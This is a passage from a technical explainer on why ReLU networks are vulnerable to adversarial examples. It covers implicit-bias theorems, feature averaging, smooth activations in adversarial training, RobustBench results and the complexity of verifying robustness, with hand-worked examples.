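- with biases: f(x) = Σⱼ yⱼ ReLU(2uⱼ − 1)
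- without biases: f(x) = Σⱼ yⱼ ReLU(uⱼ)

For d = 10,000, the squared norm ‖θ‖² is 20,004 for the network with biases and 10,001 for the network without them, so the network without biases is better by the maximum-margin criterion. The biases account for 10,000 of the difference.

Those biases made the network robust. At point i they keep every neuron except neuron i well below its threshold, so no perturbation shorter than √d/2 = 50 can change the sign of the output. Without them, every other neuron is exactly at its threshold. An attacker can then take a point of the positive class and add 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to the negative class. The 5,000 corresponding neurons each output 0.0004, which adds up to 2 and lowers the score from 1 to −1. The perturbation has length 0.04 × √5,000 ≈ 2.8, while the point has length 100.

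### One perturbation for every input

The example compares two hand-built networks. To show that training really ends up in the fragile kind, Vardi and colleagues used the KKT conditions, which force the weight vector of each neuron j into the form

wⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ xᵢ.

Here vⱼ is the neuron's output weight, sᵢⱼ is 1 if the neuron is on at xᵢ and 0 if it is off (or any value between 0 and 1 if xᵢ is on the border), and λᵢ is non-negative, and zero unless example i lies exactly on the margin. Each neuron's weight vector is thus a weighted sum of training points. If the points are nearly at right angles, a small step along Σ yᵢxᵢ changes the totals of all the neurons at once, each in the direction that most favors the wrong class.

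"Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks" proves a result for m training points of length √d whose pairwise inner products are small enough relative to d/m. At every KKT point of the max-margin problem, the network is vulnerable to a single vector along Σ yᵢxᵢ, of length of order √(d/m). Subtracting this vector from the positive examples and adding it to the negative ones flips the network's prediction on every training example. If m is proportional to d and the inner products stay bounded, the vector's length stays constant as d grows. But a ReLU network with one neuron per example classifies the same points correctly and withstands perturbations proportional to √d.

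The result holds for any width and any starting weights. The perturbation depends only on the training data, so the same one works against every one-hidden-layer network that training might reach. This is consistent with the familiar observations that one perturbation can often fool a network on many inputs and that it often transfers to other networks.

The theorem covers robustness only at the training points, and it requires fewer points than dimensions. Vardi and colleagues tested the second limit by training on random points with random labels, in d = 100 to 1,000 dimensions and with up to d^1.5 examples. At least 92% of the examples ended up within 10% of the margin, and one perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the network's predictions on all of those. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. Because random labels give a network nothing to generalise,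 these experiments don't show what happens on new inputs.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removed both limits. Its data form k clusters, each a Gaussian cloud with a single label around a centre of length √d, and the centres are nearly at right angles to one another. With at least k × (ln d)² training examples, every cluster is very likely to be represented, and a network at a KKT point classifies new examples almost perfectly, even if it has far more weights than examples. However, a single perturbation of length of order √(d/k), built from the cluster centres, flips the network's classification of almost every new example.

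A ReLU network with one neuron per cluster can classify the same data and withstand perturbations of up to √d/8. If the clusters are tight, the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, also withstands perturbations of up to some constant multiple of √d. Frei and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the robust network with a linear classifier that adds up all the centres, each multiplied by its label. Near any data point, the robust network responds to movement in one cluster's direction, whereas the linear classifier responds to movement in all k directions. The trained network is nonlinear but is also sensitive to all k. The theorem matters only when there are many clusters, since for a fixed k the lengths √(d/k) and √d grow at the same rate.

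### Feature averaging, worked by hand

Frei and colleagues' theorem does not identify the function that training produces, but Min and Vidal (2024) proposed a specific one in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*. In their setting, the K cluster centres are orthonormal (each has length 1 and all are at right angles), so after a rotation, centre k has a 1 in coordinate k and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the first half of the clusters are positive and the rest negative, and ignore the small noise around each centre.

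Min and Vidal conjectured that a ReLU network trained from small initial weights ends up, apart from a scaling factor, with two effective neurons. One points in the average direction of the positive centres and the other in the average direction of the negative centres. For K = 4 the function is

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₃ + x₄).

At the first centre, (1, 0, 0, 0), the score is 1 and the answer is correct. The attacker lowers the first two coordinates and raises the last two, each by t, a perturbation of length 2t. The first neuron's total drops to 1 − 2t and the second's rises to 2t, so the score reaches zero at t = 0.25, a distance of 0.5 from the centre. At t = 0.3 the point is (0.7, −0.3, 0.3, 0.3) and the score is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

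When K = 100, each neuron sums 50 coordinates. Changing each coordinate by only 0.01 lowers the positive total from 1 to 0.5 and raises the negative total from 0 to 0.5, so the score becomes zero. This perturbation has length 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. In general, the network fails at a distance of 1/√K, because each additional cluster gives the attacker another coordinate that affects the score at full weight.

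Now give each cluster its own neuron and square the outputs:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁)² + ReLU(x₂)² − ReLU(x₃)² − ReLU(x₄)².

An attacker who lowers x₁ by a and raises the negative coordinates by b₃ and b₄ needs b₃² + b₄² ≥ (1 − a)² to flip the first centre. The squared length of the perturbation, a² + b₃² + b₄², is therefore at least a² + (1 − a)², which has a minimum of ½ at a = ½. So the network is robust to perturbations shorter than √½ ≈ 0.71, and the same argument works for any number of clusters. The attack that defeated the averaging network at K = 100 produces, on this network, a negative total of 50 × 0.01² = 0.005 against a positive total of 0.99² ≈ 0.98.

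No classifier can do better than this, because the centres are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart and an attacker who can move each point half that distance can bring points from two opposite clusters together.

To be robust, the network needs both separate neurons and a way to suppress weak responses, either with a power or with a bias as in ReLU(2xₖ − 1). Without the squares, when K = 100, an attacker can bring the score to zero at a distance of about 0.14 by raising all 50 negative coordinates by 1/51 and lowering x₁ to 50/51.

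| Network | Distance to failure, K = 4 | Distance to failure, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Two averaged neurons | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| One ReLU per cluster, no bias | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| One ReLU per cluster, with bias | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One squared ReLU per cluster | 0.71 | 0.71 |

With noisy clusters, these distances hold with high probability if the input dimension is large compared with K² times the noise variance. All four networks classify clean data correctly, so test accuracy does not show which one training has produced.

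### How the activation decides what a neuron learns

Min and Vidal's polynomial ReLU, or pReLU, replaces a neuron's output with ReLU(w · x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹, which is the ordinary ReLU when p = 1. For an input of length 1, this equals the ReLU output multiplied by (cos θ)ᵖ⁻¹, where θ is the angle between w and x. Raising p above 1 therefore weakens the neuron's response to inputs less aligned with w, and the network is no longer piecewise linear.

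The choice of p also changes what the neurons learn. When the initial weights are very small, training has two phases. First the neurons rotate while staying short, and then they grow in the directions they have reached. In the rotation phase, a neuron with a positive output weight turns towards

Σₖ yₖ · p · cosᵖ⁻¹(μₖ, w) · μₖ,

where the sum runs over the centres μₖ for which the neuron is on.

Suppose a neuron's weights point in the direction (0.8, 0.6), between two positive centres. With p = 1, both centres pull equally, so the combined pull is along (1, 1) and the neuron turns towards the average. With p = 3, the pulls are 3 × 0.64 = 1.92 and 3 × 0.36 = 1.08. Their ratio, 1.78, exceeds the ratio of the neuron's weights, 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33, so the neuron turns towards the first centre. The imbalance grows as it turns, until the neuron aligns with that centre. With p = 2, the pull is parallel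 to the neuron and causes no rotation, which is consistent with the proofs requiring p above 2.

Min and Vidal proved part of this account. They proved the distances to failure for the averaging network and for the per-cluster network with p ≥ 2. For a training set made up of the exact cluster centres, they also proved that early in training, with p = 1, a positive neuron close to the average direction stays close to it, and with p ≥ 3, a neuron that starts outside a narrow cone around that direction cannot enter it. They conjectured that training then converges to the two functions, and supported this with simulations. In 1,000 dimensions with ten clusters and 2,000 neurons, networks with p = 1 came close to the averaging function and networks with p = 3 came close to the per-cluster one.

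Both halves of the conjecture now have proofs, under somewhat different conditions. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved the ReLU half in *Feature Averaging*. They showed that ordinary gradient descent, with finite steps and in finite time, drives every neuron towards the average of its class's centres, and that a perturbation of the expected size then reduces accuracy to almost zero. Their proof fixes the output weights and requires an input dimension of at least order K¹⁰, which is far from realistic even for ten clusters. They don't claim that this is the weakest possible condition, and their simulation shows the averaging with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

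*Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proves the other half for every p above 2. GMMs are Gaussian mixture models, the clustered data described above. If the clusters are tight enough, the trained network withstands perturbations close to the maximum of 0.71. The proof uses the squared-error loss and assumes that, at the start of training, each centre has at least one neuron clearly closer to it than to any other centre. Random initial weights in high dimensions do not satisfy this assumption, because almost every neuron starts nearly at right angles to every centre. In simulations, training from random weights still reached the robust solution. With 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a four-layer ReLU network was about as fragile as one with a single hidden layer.

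The practical evidence for pReLU is more tentative, because real images are not orthonormal clusters. Min and Vidal trained networks to tell even from odd handwritten digits, where each digit is roughly a cluster. Robust accuracy rose with p, and accuracy on clean images rose slightly too. However, the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the mechanism in the theorem cannot fully explain the improvement. Min and Vidal suggest instead that the hidden layer keeps more distinct patterns within each class when p is larger, since its activity varied in more directions.

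### Finer labels

The averaging network merges clusters that share a label, so one possible remedy is to train on labels that separate them. Li and colleagues proved that this works for plain ReLU networks. They trained a network to predict which of the K clusters an input belongs to, then built a two-class classifier by adding the predicted probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracting those of the negative ones. With these labels, gradient descent aligns each neuron with a single cluster centre, and the classifier withstands perturbations of the largest possible size, up to a constant factor.

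The labels alone do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues also constructed a network that predicts every cluster correctly and is still fragile. Its score for each cluster is the cluster's own coordinate plus the sum of all the coordinates in its class. For K = 100, at the first centre, that cluster scores 2 and the 49 other positive clusters score 1. Lowering every positive coordinate and raising every negative one by about 0.02, a perturbation of length 0.2, brings the top score just below 1 and all 50 negative scores just above 1, so the two-class answer is wrong. The result therefore also depends on the implicit bias, which in this case favours the robust solution.

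One experiment tested the averaging explanation on CIFAR-10 by merging its ten classes into two groups of five. One ResNet-18, a standard image network, was trained on the two merged labels and another on the original ten, both without adversarial training. When both were tested on the two-group task, the network trained on ten labels had higher robust accuracy against l2 attacks. The same was true for classifying MNIST digits as even or odd. These results are consistent with the explanation, but the theory covers only networks with one hidden layer, and the experiment doesn't show that averaging causes the deeper network's fragility.

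### Directions that training never touches

The maximum-margin theorem describes training that continues forever. After finite training, a network can also be fragile because training has left part of its weights unchanged. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies data that lie in a linear subspace of the input space. Each gradient step adds a combination of training inputs to a neuron's weights, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial values.

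Those leftover weights have no effect on the data, but an attacker can move an input off the data's subspace. Suppose inputs have d dimensions, the data leave ℓ of them unused, and a fraction q of the neurons is on at a given input. With standard initial weights, the gradient in the unused directions has length at least √(qℓ/2d). CIFAR-10 images come close to this setting, since 98 directions capture 90% of their variance. If the images lay exactly in those 98 of 3,072 directions and half the neurons were on, the gradient off the subspace would have length at least 0.49. At that slope, a score of 5 would fall to zero within about 10 units, while a typical input in the theory has length 55.

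A large gradient does not prove that an adversarial example exists, because the slope may change as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore proved a separate theorem, which shows that moving any input in the subspace along a single direction outside it flips the network's answer. This theorem requires many more unused directions than neurons. With the CIFAR-10 figures, the hidden layer can have at most about eight neurons, although the gradient bound holds for any width.

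Two proposed remedies shrink the untrained component of the weights, which lies outside the data subspace. One is to make the initial weights smaller by a factor of √(2d), about 78 for CIFAR-10, which reduces the off-subspace gradient to at most 1/√d ≈ 0.018. The other is to add an l2 penalty on the weights, which multiplies the untrained component by a number slightly below 1 at every training step. In tests with a three-layer network on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions, smaller initial weights in the first layer increased the distance to the nearest adversarial example that PGD found, but did almost nothing against attacks confined to the data subspace, so this remedy does not address feature averaging. Small initial weights also matter for the robust pReLU solution, because large ones leave the same untrained component behind.

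By the KKT formula, each neuron in the limit is a sum of training points, so with enough training the leftover part of the weights becomes negligible relative to the trained part. But the loss gradient shrinks exponentially as the scores grow, so the trained part grows slowly. Melamed and colleagues estimate that the smallest score on the training data stays at order log² d or below for any number of steps polynomial in d. The leftover weights can therefore still matter after any practical amount of training.

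### When the best margin arrives too slowly

Slow growth is a problem even when the implicit bias points to the most robust network. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved this for gradient descent (GD) on about the smallest network that can show it. There is one input, one training point of each class at x = −1 and x = 1, and two ReLU neurons:

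f(x) = ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂).

Gradient flow converges, up to scale, to ReLU((x + 1)/2) − ReLU((1 − x)/2), which equals x between the two points, −1 and 1. Its decision boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from each point, and no classifier can do better. Gradient descent has the same limit but approaches it slowly. For almost all starting weights that classify both points correctly, the difference between 1 and the boundary's distance to the nearest point shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t) after t steps.

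The reason is visible in the formula for the boundary. Once each neuron is on for only one of the two points, the boundary lies at

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The numerator converges to a constant that depends on the starting weights and is almost never zero. The denominator grows like ln(t), because updates under the exponential loss shrink as the scores rise.

For example, suppose training starts from w₁ = 2.8, w₂ = −0.2 and zero biases, with a step size of 0.1. The boundary x* starts at 0, the best position. Training first pushes it away, because the neuron with the smaller weight has the larger loss and changes faster. After about 300 steps the boundary is near 0.21, so the distance to the nearer training point has dropped from 1 to 0.79. The boundary then moves back toward 0, with x* ≈ 1.3/(ln(0.1t) + 1.5) after t steps. The distance is about 0.90 after a million steps and 0.95 after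 a trillion. Reaching 0.99 would take about 10⁵⁷ steps.

In this example the network keeps most of its robustness throughout, and the theorem concerns the last part of the gap. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove the slow rate only for two neurons, but they argue that larger networks are unlikely to avoid it, since the same dynamics can occur in a small part of them. In Li and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, reaching the feature-averaging solution takes only on the order of 1/η training steps, where η is the step size.

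Larger steps late in training could help. For linear classifiers, increasing the step size as the loss falls improves the convergence rate from 1/ln(t) to 1/t. Vardi and colleagues raised the learning rate by a factor of 1.1 every 100 iterations to get close to a KKT point in their experiments. But in a ReLU network, a step that is too large can switch a neuron off permanently. Smorodinsky and colleagues also note that these faster methods may not share gradient descent's implicit bias.

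## Is the weakness peculiar to ReLU networks?

After ordinary training, networks with smooth activations fail in the same two ways as ReLU networks. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and every border between linear regions comes from such a jump. Softplus, GELU and SiLU (also known as Swish) change slope gradually instead. SiLU multiplies its input z by the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Smooth activations can make adversarial training work better.

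### Smooth networks fail too

The first failure occurs near the training data. *Unbounded Output Networks for Classification* (2018) applied the fast gradient sign method to a SiLU network trained normally on handwritten digits. At ε = 0.25, the network classified 0.58% of the 10,000 test digits correctly, compared with 10.6% for Goodfellow and colleagues' piecewise linear maxout network at the same ε. The two networks differ in more than their activations, so the comparison doesn't show that SiLU is worse, but the SiLU result does show that smoothness alone doesn't protect a network.

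Theory also suggests that the weakness is not peculiar to ReLU networks, since Montanari and Wu's result on random networks covers smooth activations. A random ReLU network's gradient barely changes when an attack crosses the borders between its linear regions, so smoothing those borders would make little difference.

Far from the data, smooth activations such as softplus, GELU and SiLU behave almost exactly like ReLU, because they approach it as z becomes large in either direction. With SiLU in the two-neuron example network, the score at (2, 1) is 2.13 instead of 2, but at (20, 10) it is 20.0005 instead of 20. The network's confidence there is practically the same as with ReLU.

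Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, mostly use GELU or gated activations, which multiply one signal by a smooth function of another. These models are vulnerable too. NIST's taxonomy describes attackers who use gradients to search for text that makes a language model ignore its safety training. These attacks replace whole pieces of text, so the perturbation budgets used for images don't apply.

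### A better-informed attack

Smooth activation functions help with adversarial training, which uses gradients both to build each adversarial example and to update the weights. An inactive ReLU has zero gradient, so it contributes to neither step.

PGD could not move from (−2, 1) in the left wedge of the example network. It can if the attack computes its gradient with the slopes of a sharpened softplus, log(1 + e¹⁰ᶻ)/10, while the network itself keeps its ReLUs. The first neuron's total is −1, where the softplus slope is about 0.00005, and the second neuron's slope is smaller still. Both entries of the gradient are tiny but positive. PGD uses only their signs, so with a budget of 0.6 it moves to (−1.4, 1.6), where the ReLU network's score is 0.2 and the answer has changed.

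In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) used the same substitution to find out where in training ReLU hurts robustness. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a one-step attack and an l∞ budget of 4/255, then measured robust accuracy with 200 steps of PGD. Every finished network in this table is an ordinary ReLU network, and only the gradients used in training differ.

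| Softplus slopes replace ReLU slopes in | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| The attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| The weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Using softplus in the network itself as well raised robust accuracy to 38.7%, for a total gain of 5.7 points. A network that kept ReLU achieved about two thirds of that gain, so much of the apparent weakness of ReLU networks was a difficulty in training them.

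SiLU did best, at 42.3%. Smoothness seems to help even without a response to negative inputs, since Xie and colleagues found that a smooth function that, like ReLU, is exactly zero for negative inputs still reached 40.3%. They also varied the parameter of ELU, which is smooth at one setting and has a corner at all others. Robust accuracy fell by 7.9 points as the corner sharpened, while a version that stays smooth at every setting lost at most 0.5.

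Smoothness helps the weight updates by making the loss change more predictably. In a smooth network, the change in the loss gradient between two settings of the weights is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them, so it vanishes as the settings get closer. For ReLU networks, *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) adds a constant to this bound to allow for jumps in the gradient, so the bound no longer goes to zero.

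### Smaller gains on CIFAR-10

The ImageNet result carried over only partly to CIFAR-10, where Xie and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 with AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 8/255. GELU improved robust accuracy over ReLU by 0.7 points and softplus by 2.3, but SiLU, their best activation on ImageNet, did significantly worse than ReLU. SiLU's training error was also 4.1 points higher than ReLU's, so the network was underfitting.

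*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports experiments with a stronger, ten-step training attack and a larger network, WideResNet-28-10. SiLU beat ReLU by 0.8 points, and by 1.13 points with 500,000 extra images. Ten repeats of the ReLU baseline varied by about 0.2 points, so the gain is probably real but small. Adding the extra images changed the ranking of the other activations, and the paper concludes that ReLU "remains a good choice".

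One reason for the mixed results is robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising during adversarial training after robust accuracy on new images has started to fall. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2021) related this to an activation's curvature, defined as the largest value of its second derivative. After 200 passes through CIFAR-10, a ReLU network had 82.5% robust accuracy on the training images and 49.3% on test images. A SiLU network, with much lower curvature, had 56.2% and 48.9%. The gap shrank from 33 points to 7, but only because the SiLU network fitted the training images less well.

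SiLU had a clearer advantage on CIFAR-100. At the end of training, its robust accuracy on test images was 24.3%, against 18.8% for ReLU. Stopping training at each network's best point left almost no difference, with 25.8% for SiLU and 25.9% for ReLU.

The effect did not require a smooth activation. Leaky ReLU has a corner, but raising the slope on its negative side softens the bend. With a negative-side slope of 0.5, the gap was 4 points. Low curvature and a softer bend both bring the activation closer to a straight line, which limits what the network can fit.

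The most detailed recent comparison is *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026). They adjusted the steepness of three smooth families and found the best robust accuracy at curvatures between 4 and 10, above SiLU's 0.5 and below ReLU's, which is effectively infinite. Both groups tested the steepened SiLU, z/(1 + e^(−βz)), whose curvature is β/2. The robust accuracies below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which Singla and colleagues measured with 20-step PGD and Yu and colleagues with AutoAttack.

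| Activation | Singla and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 51.1% | 51.4% |
| GELU | 50.2% | 51.7% |
| SiLU | 49.4% | 48.1% |
| Steepened SiLU (β = 10 and β = 14) | 51.4% | 54.8% |

With β = 14, the steepened SiLU never differs from ReLU by more than 0.02, so the winning activation is a ReLU with a slightly rounded corner. That fits the view that the corner's main effect is to obstruct training. The size of the gain is less certain. Singla and colleagues' version, whose curvature of 5 is inside the recommended range, beat ReLU by only 0.3 points. Yu and colleagues used a more elaborate training method, trained each setting once, and tuned their own activations while leaving the familiar ones at their default shapes.

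They argue that this is because curvatures in this range lead training to flatter regions of the loss, which tend to generalise better. But they measured flatness on networks with ordinary training, not on the adversarially trained ones. Curvature can't be the only factor, since ELU, with a curvature of 1, reached only 43.1%, far below GELU, which has a curvature of 0.8.

Small changes to the training recipe can reverse the ranking of activation functions. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) compared eleven activations in a ResNet-18 by their accuracy under a single-step attack, which probably overstates robustness. With a fixed learning rate, ReLU came first with 68.0%, against 49.7% for softplus. With a decaying learning rate, softplus reached 58.9% and ReLU 50.7%. In models that score image quality, *Robustness as Architecture*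 (2025) found that smooth activations were a weak defence on their own and more useful when combined with a training-based defence.

### Benchmark standings

As of April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million synthetic images, had 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. A WideResNet with ordinary training had 0.0%, and Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which started this line of work, had 44.04%.

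The leaderboard lists architectures but mostly leaves out activations, though some can be traced. The SiLU network from *Uncovering the Limits* ranked 13th with 65.87%, and a WideResNet-28-10 with an adjustable form of SiLU had 61.55% with about 6 million synthetic images. The same architecture reached 67.73% with 20 million synthetic images and a different training loss. The best transformer listed had 57.58%. The entries differ in size, data and training method, so their order is weak evidence about activations.

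*Uncovering the Limits* tested several changes separately. Adversarial training alone took the WideResNet-28-10 to 50.8% robust accuracy. Adding 500,000 images raised that by 7.6 points, averaging the weights over the course of training by 1.4 points (without the extra images), and changing ReLU to SiLU by about one point. On CIFAR-10, then, the choice of activation accounts for a few of the roughly 50 points of robust accuracy that separate an undefended network from an adversarially trained one.

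On ImageNet, the best model on the leaderboard had about 59.6% robust accuracy at 4/255 in mid-2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) names two large networks as strong performers there, the transformer Swin-L and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-L, and the standard versions of both use GELU. Xie and colleagues reached 58.6% in 2020 with a large SiLU network, although they tested it with PGD instead of AutoAttack. The case for smooth activations is strongest on ImageNet, where their controlled comparison showed a gain of 9.3 points. However, that comparison used a one-step training attack, the setting where better gradients can help most.

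### Where ReLU survives

ReLU is still the default in many image networks, including the standard ResNets. The original sparse autoencoders also use ReLU, because most of their features have to be exactly zero and softplus never outputs zero. Later ones meet the same requirement with JumpReLU, which zeroes every value below a learned threshold, or TopK, which keeps the k largest values and zeroes the rest.

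JumpReLU and TopK are less smooth than ReLU because their outputs jump as well as their slopes. An earlier defence used TopK in an image classifier, under the name k-winners-take-all, and its apparent robustness came mostly from gradient masking. RobustBench lists its robust accuracy as 18.50% under AutoAttack but only 7.40% under a more persistent attack, and a tailored attack reduced another model with this activation to 0.16%. Anyone who uses gradients to test the stability of sparse autoencoder features has to allow for the same problem.

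### What lower curvature buys

Smoothing the activation is an indirect way to make the network's gradient change slowly as the input moves. One can also penalise such changes during training. Suppose the score must change by c to reach the decision boundary, the gradient has length ‖g‖, and the score curves towards the boundary at a rate ν along the gradient. Setting ‖g‖t + ½νt² = c gives the distance to the boundary:

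t = (‖g‖/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

With c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 1, the distance is 0.33 for ν = 12 and 0.5 for ν = 4. As ν approaches zero, it rises to c/‖g‖ = 1, the distance for a linear function. Singla and colleagues use a more general form of this result to argue that low-curvature activations should make networks more robust, though their SiLU network was slightly less robust than their ReLU network.

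*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) penalizes curvature through the activation function. Softplus with sharpness β has a curvature of β/4, so a small β makes each layer nearly linear. But softplus outputs log(2)/β at zero, which grows without limit as β shrinks, and stacking layers makes the problem worse. The paper therefore shifts the curve to pass through the origin. Training adjusts β along with the weights, and a penalty keeps β small.

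Other methods penalise the curvature of the whole function. On RobustBench, a ResNet-18 trained with a penalty on changes in the loss gradient has a robust accuracy of 38.50%. A WideResNet-40-8 trained to keep the loss close to linear around each image reaches 52.84%, which is higher than Mądry and colleagues' network.

More linear networks are more robust, which is compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that linearity causes adversarial examples. By the formula, removing curvature lengthens the distance to the boundary only up to c/‖g‖, so any further gain has to come from a larger score or a smaller gradient. Training can achieve both more reliably on a nearly linear function, because a few gradient steps then find a perturbation close to the worst one.

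For l∞ attacks the limit is c/‖g‖₁, where c is the network's score and g is its gradient. Even a linear network therefore fails when its score is smaller than ε‖g‖₁, the most that an attack of size ε can change its output.

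## How much of a ReLU network's robustness can be proved?

In principle, any robustness a ReLU network has can be proved. The network's score is linear on each of finitely many regions, so a program called a verifier can check whether any perturbation within a budget changes the answer. The verifier either proves that none does or finds one that does. In practice, the number of regions limits what a verifier can prove. Proofs are feasible for small networks, for problems in which only a few input values can vary, and for networks whose training made them easy to check.

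### Checking every case

An input and an l∞ budget ε define a box of allowed inputs. Fixing an activation pattern, meaning which neurons are on and which are off, makes the score linear and adds one linear inequality per neuron. Finding the lowest score for that pattern is then a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. If the lowest score is above zero for every pattern, no attack within the budget can turn a "yes" into a "no". If it reaches zero for some pattern, the point where it does so is an adversarial example.

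A network with N neurons has 2ᴺ patterns, so a verifier has to avoid checking most of them. One approach is to write the whole problem as a mixed-integer program, in which some variables may take only whole values, and to run a general-purpose solver on it. Suppose a neuron has total z and output y, and z can range from a negative number L to a positive number U within the box. Add a variable s and a switch q that must be 0 or 1, and require

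y − s = z, 0 ≤ y ≤ U(1 − q), 0 ≤ s ≤ −Lq.

When q = 0, s must be zero, so y = z and the neuron is on. When q = 1, y must be zero and z = −s, so the neuron is off. A neuron whose total keeps the same sign throughout the box needs no switch. The number of cases therefore depends on how many neurons are undecided, that is, on for some inputs in the box and off for others.

### Why verification is hard in general

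The general problem is to decide whether some input that meets given linear conditions produces an output that meets other linear conditions. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, agreed with the claim but found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof.

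Proving that verification is NP-complete requires showing that a proposed solution can be checked quickly. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing an input and running the network on it, but they did not show that if a suitable input exists, there is one with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guessed the activation pattern, which takes one bit per neuron, and solved the remaining linear program. Their argument also bounds the number of digits needed and implies that verification takes polynomial time when the number of ReLU neurons is fixed, however many inputs the network has.

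The other half has to show that verification is at least as hard as 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether clauses such as "A or B or not C" can all be true at once. A network's inputs are real numbers, so the proof needs a component that forces each input to be 0 (false) or 1 (true). Katz and colleagues used ReLU(t − x) + ReLU(x + t − 1) for a small t, and claimed that for x between 0 and 1 its output lies between 0 and t only when x is within t of 0 or 1. But with t = 0.1, the output never exceeds 0.1 for any x between 0 and 1 (at x = 0.2, for example, it is 0), so the component excludes none of these inputs. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1.

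They also proved that a single hidden layer is enough to make the problem hard. For a formula with n variables, their network computes

f(x) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ_clauses ReLU(1 − T),

where two ReLUs produce each absolute value. T adds up the three terms of a clause, counting xᵢ for a variable and 1 − xᵢ for its negation. Each absolute value is at most ½ and reaches ½ only at 0 or 1, while a clause with no true term subtracts 1. The score therefore reaches n/2 exactly when the inputs describe a way to make the formula true. At the point where every input is ½, the score is 0. Asking whether an attacker with an l∞ budget of ½ can raise it to n/2 is the same as solving the formula, so even a small network can pose a hard robustness question.

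Sälzer and Lange showed that the verification problem stays NP-hard when the weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero. However, NP-hardness is a worst-case result, so it does not show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. It rules out a polynomial-time method only if P ≠ NP, and it does not show that verification must take exponential time.

### One input worked by hand

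The two-neuron example shows how verifiers avoid checking most of the cases. At (2, 1) the score is 3 − 1 = 2. Under l∞ perturbations of size at most ε, x₁ + x₂ ranges from 3 − 2ε to 3 + 2ε, and x₁ − x₂ ranges from 1 − 2ε to 1 + 2ε.

The method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, passes these ranges through the network. The score is at least the lowest output of the x₁ + x₂ neuron minus the highest output of the x₁ − x₂ neuron, which is (3 − 2ε) − (1 + 2ε) = 2 − 4ε. This proves that the answer stays "yes" for every ε below 0.5. The bound is lower than the true minimum score because it sets x₁ to its lowest value in one neuron and its highest in the other, and no single input can do both.

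Linear bounds avoid this by keeping each neuron's formula in terms of the inputs. Up to ε = 0.5 both neurons are on, and the bound 2 − 2ε is exact. Beyond that the x₁ − x₂ neuron is undecided, so the verifier replaces its ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. At ε = 0.6 the total z = x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.2 to 2.2. The line that joins the ReLU's values at the two ends is 0.917z + 0.183. The score is then at least

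x₁ + x₂ − 0.917(x₁ − x₂) − 0.183 = 0.083x₁ + 1.917x₂ − 0.183.

The lowest value of this formula in the box is 0.7, at the corner (1.4, 0.4), while the true lowest score is 0.8. For larger budgets, the same calculation gives a lowest value of 2.5 − 3ε, which is positive up to ε = 0.83. Allowing the switch q in the mixed-integer program to take any value between 0 and 1 produces the same line.

Splitting the undecided neuron into its two cases closes the remaining gap. If the neuron is on, the score is 2x₂, which is at least 2 − 2ε. If it is off, the score is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 3 − 2ε. The smaller bound, 2 − 2ε, is positive for every ε below 1, which is the true radius. The x₁ + x₂ neuron stays on throughout, so the proof needs two cases instead of four.

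| Budget ε | Interval bound | Linear bound | After splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | −1.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Radius certified | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1 |

A negative lower bound does not mean that an adversarial example exists. At ε = 0.9, both of the methods that need less computation fail to prove robustness, although the network is robust.

### Branch and bound

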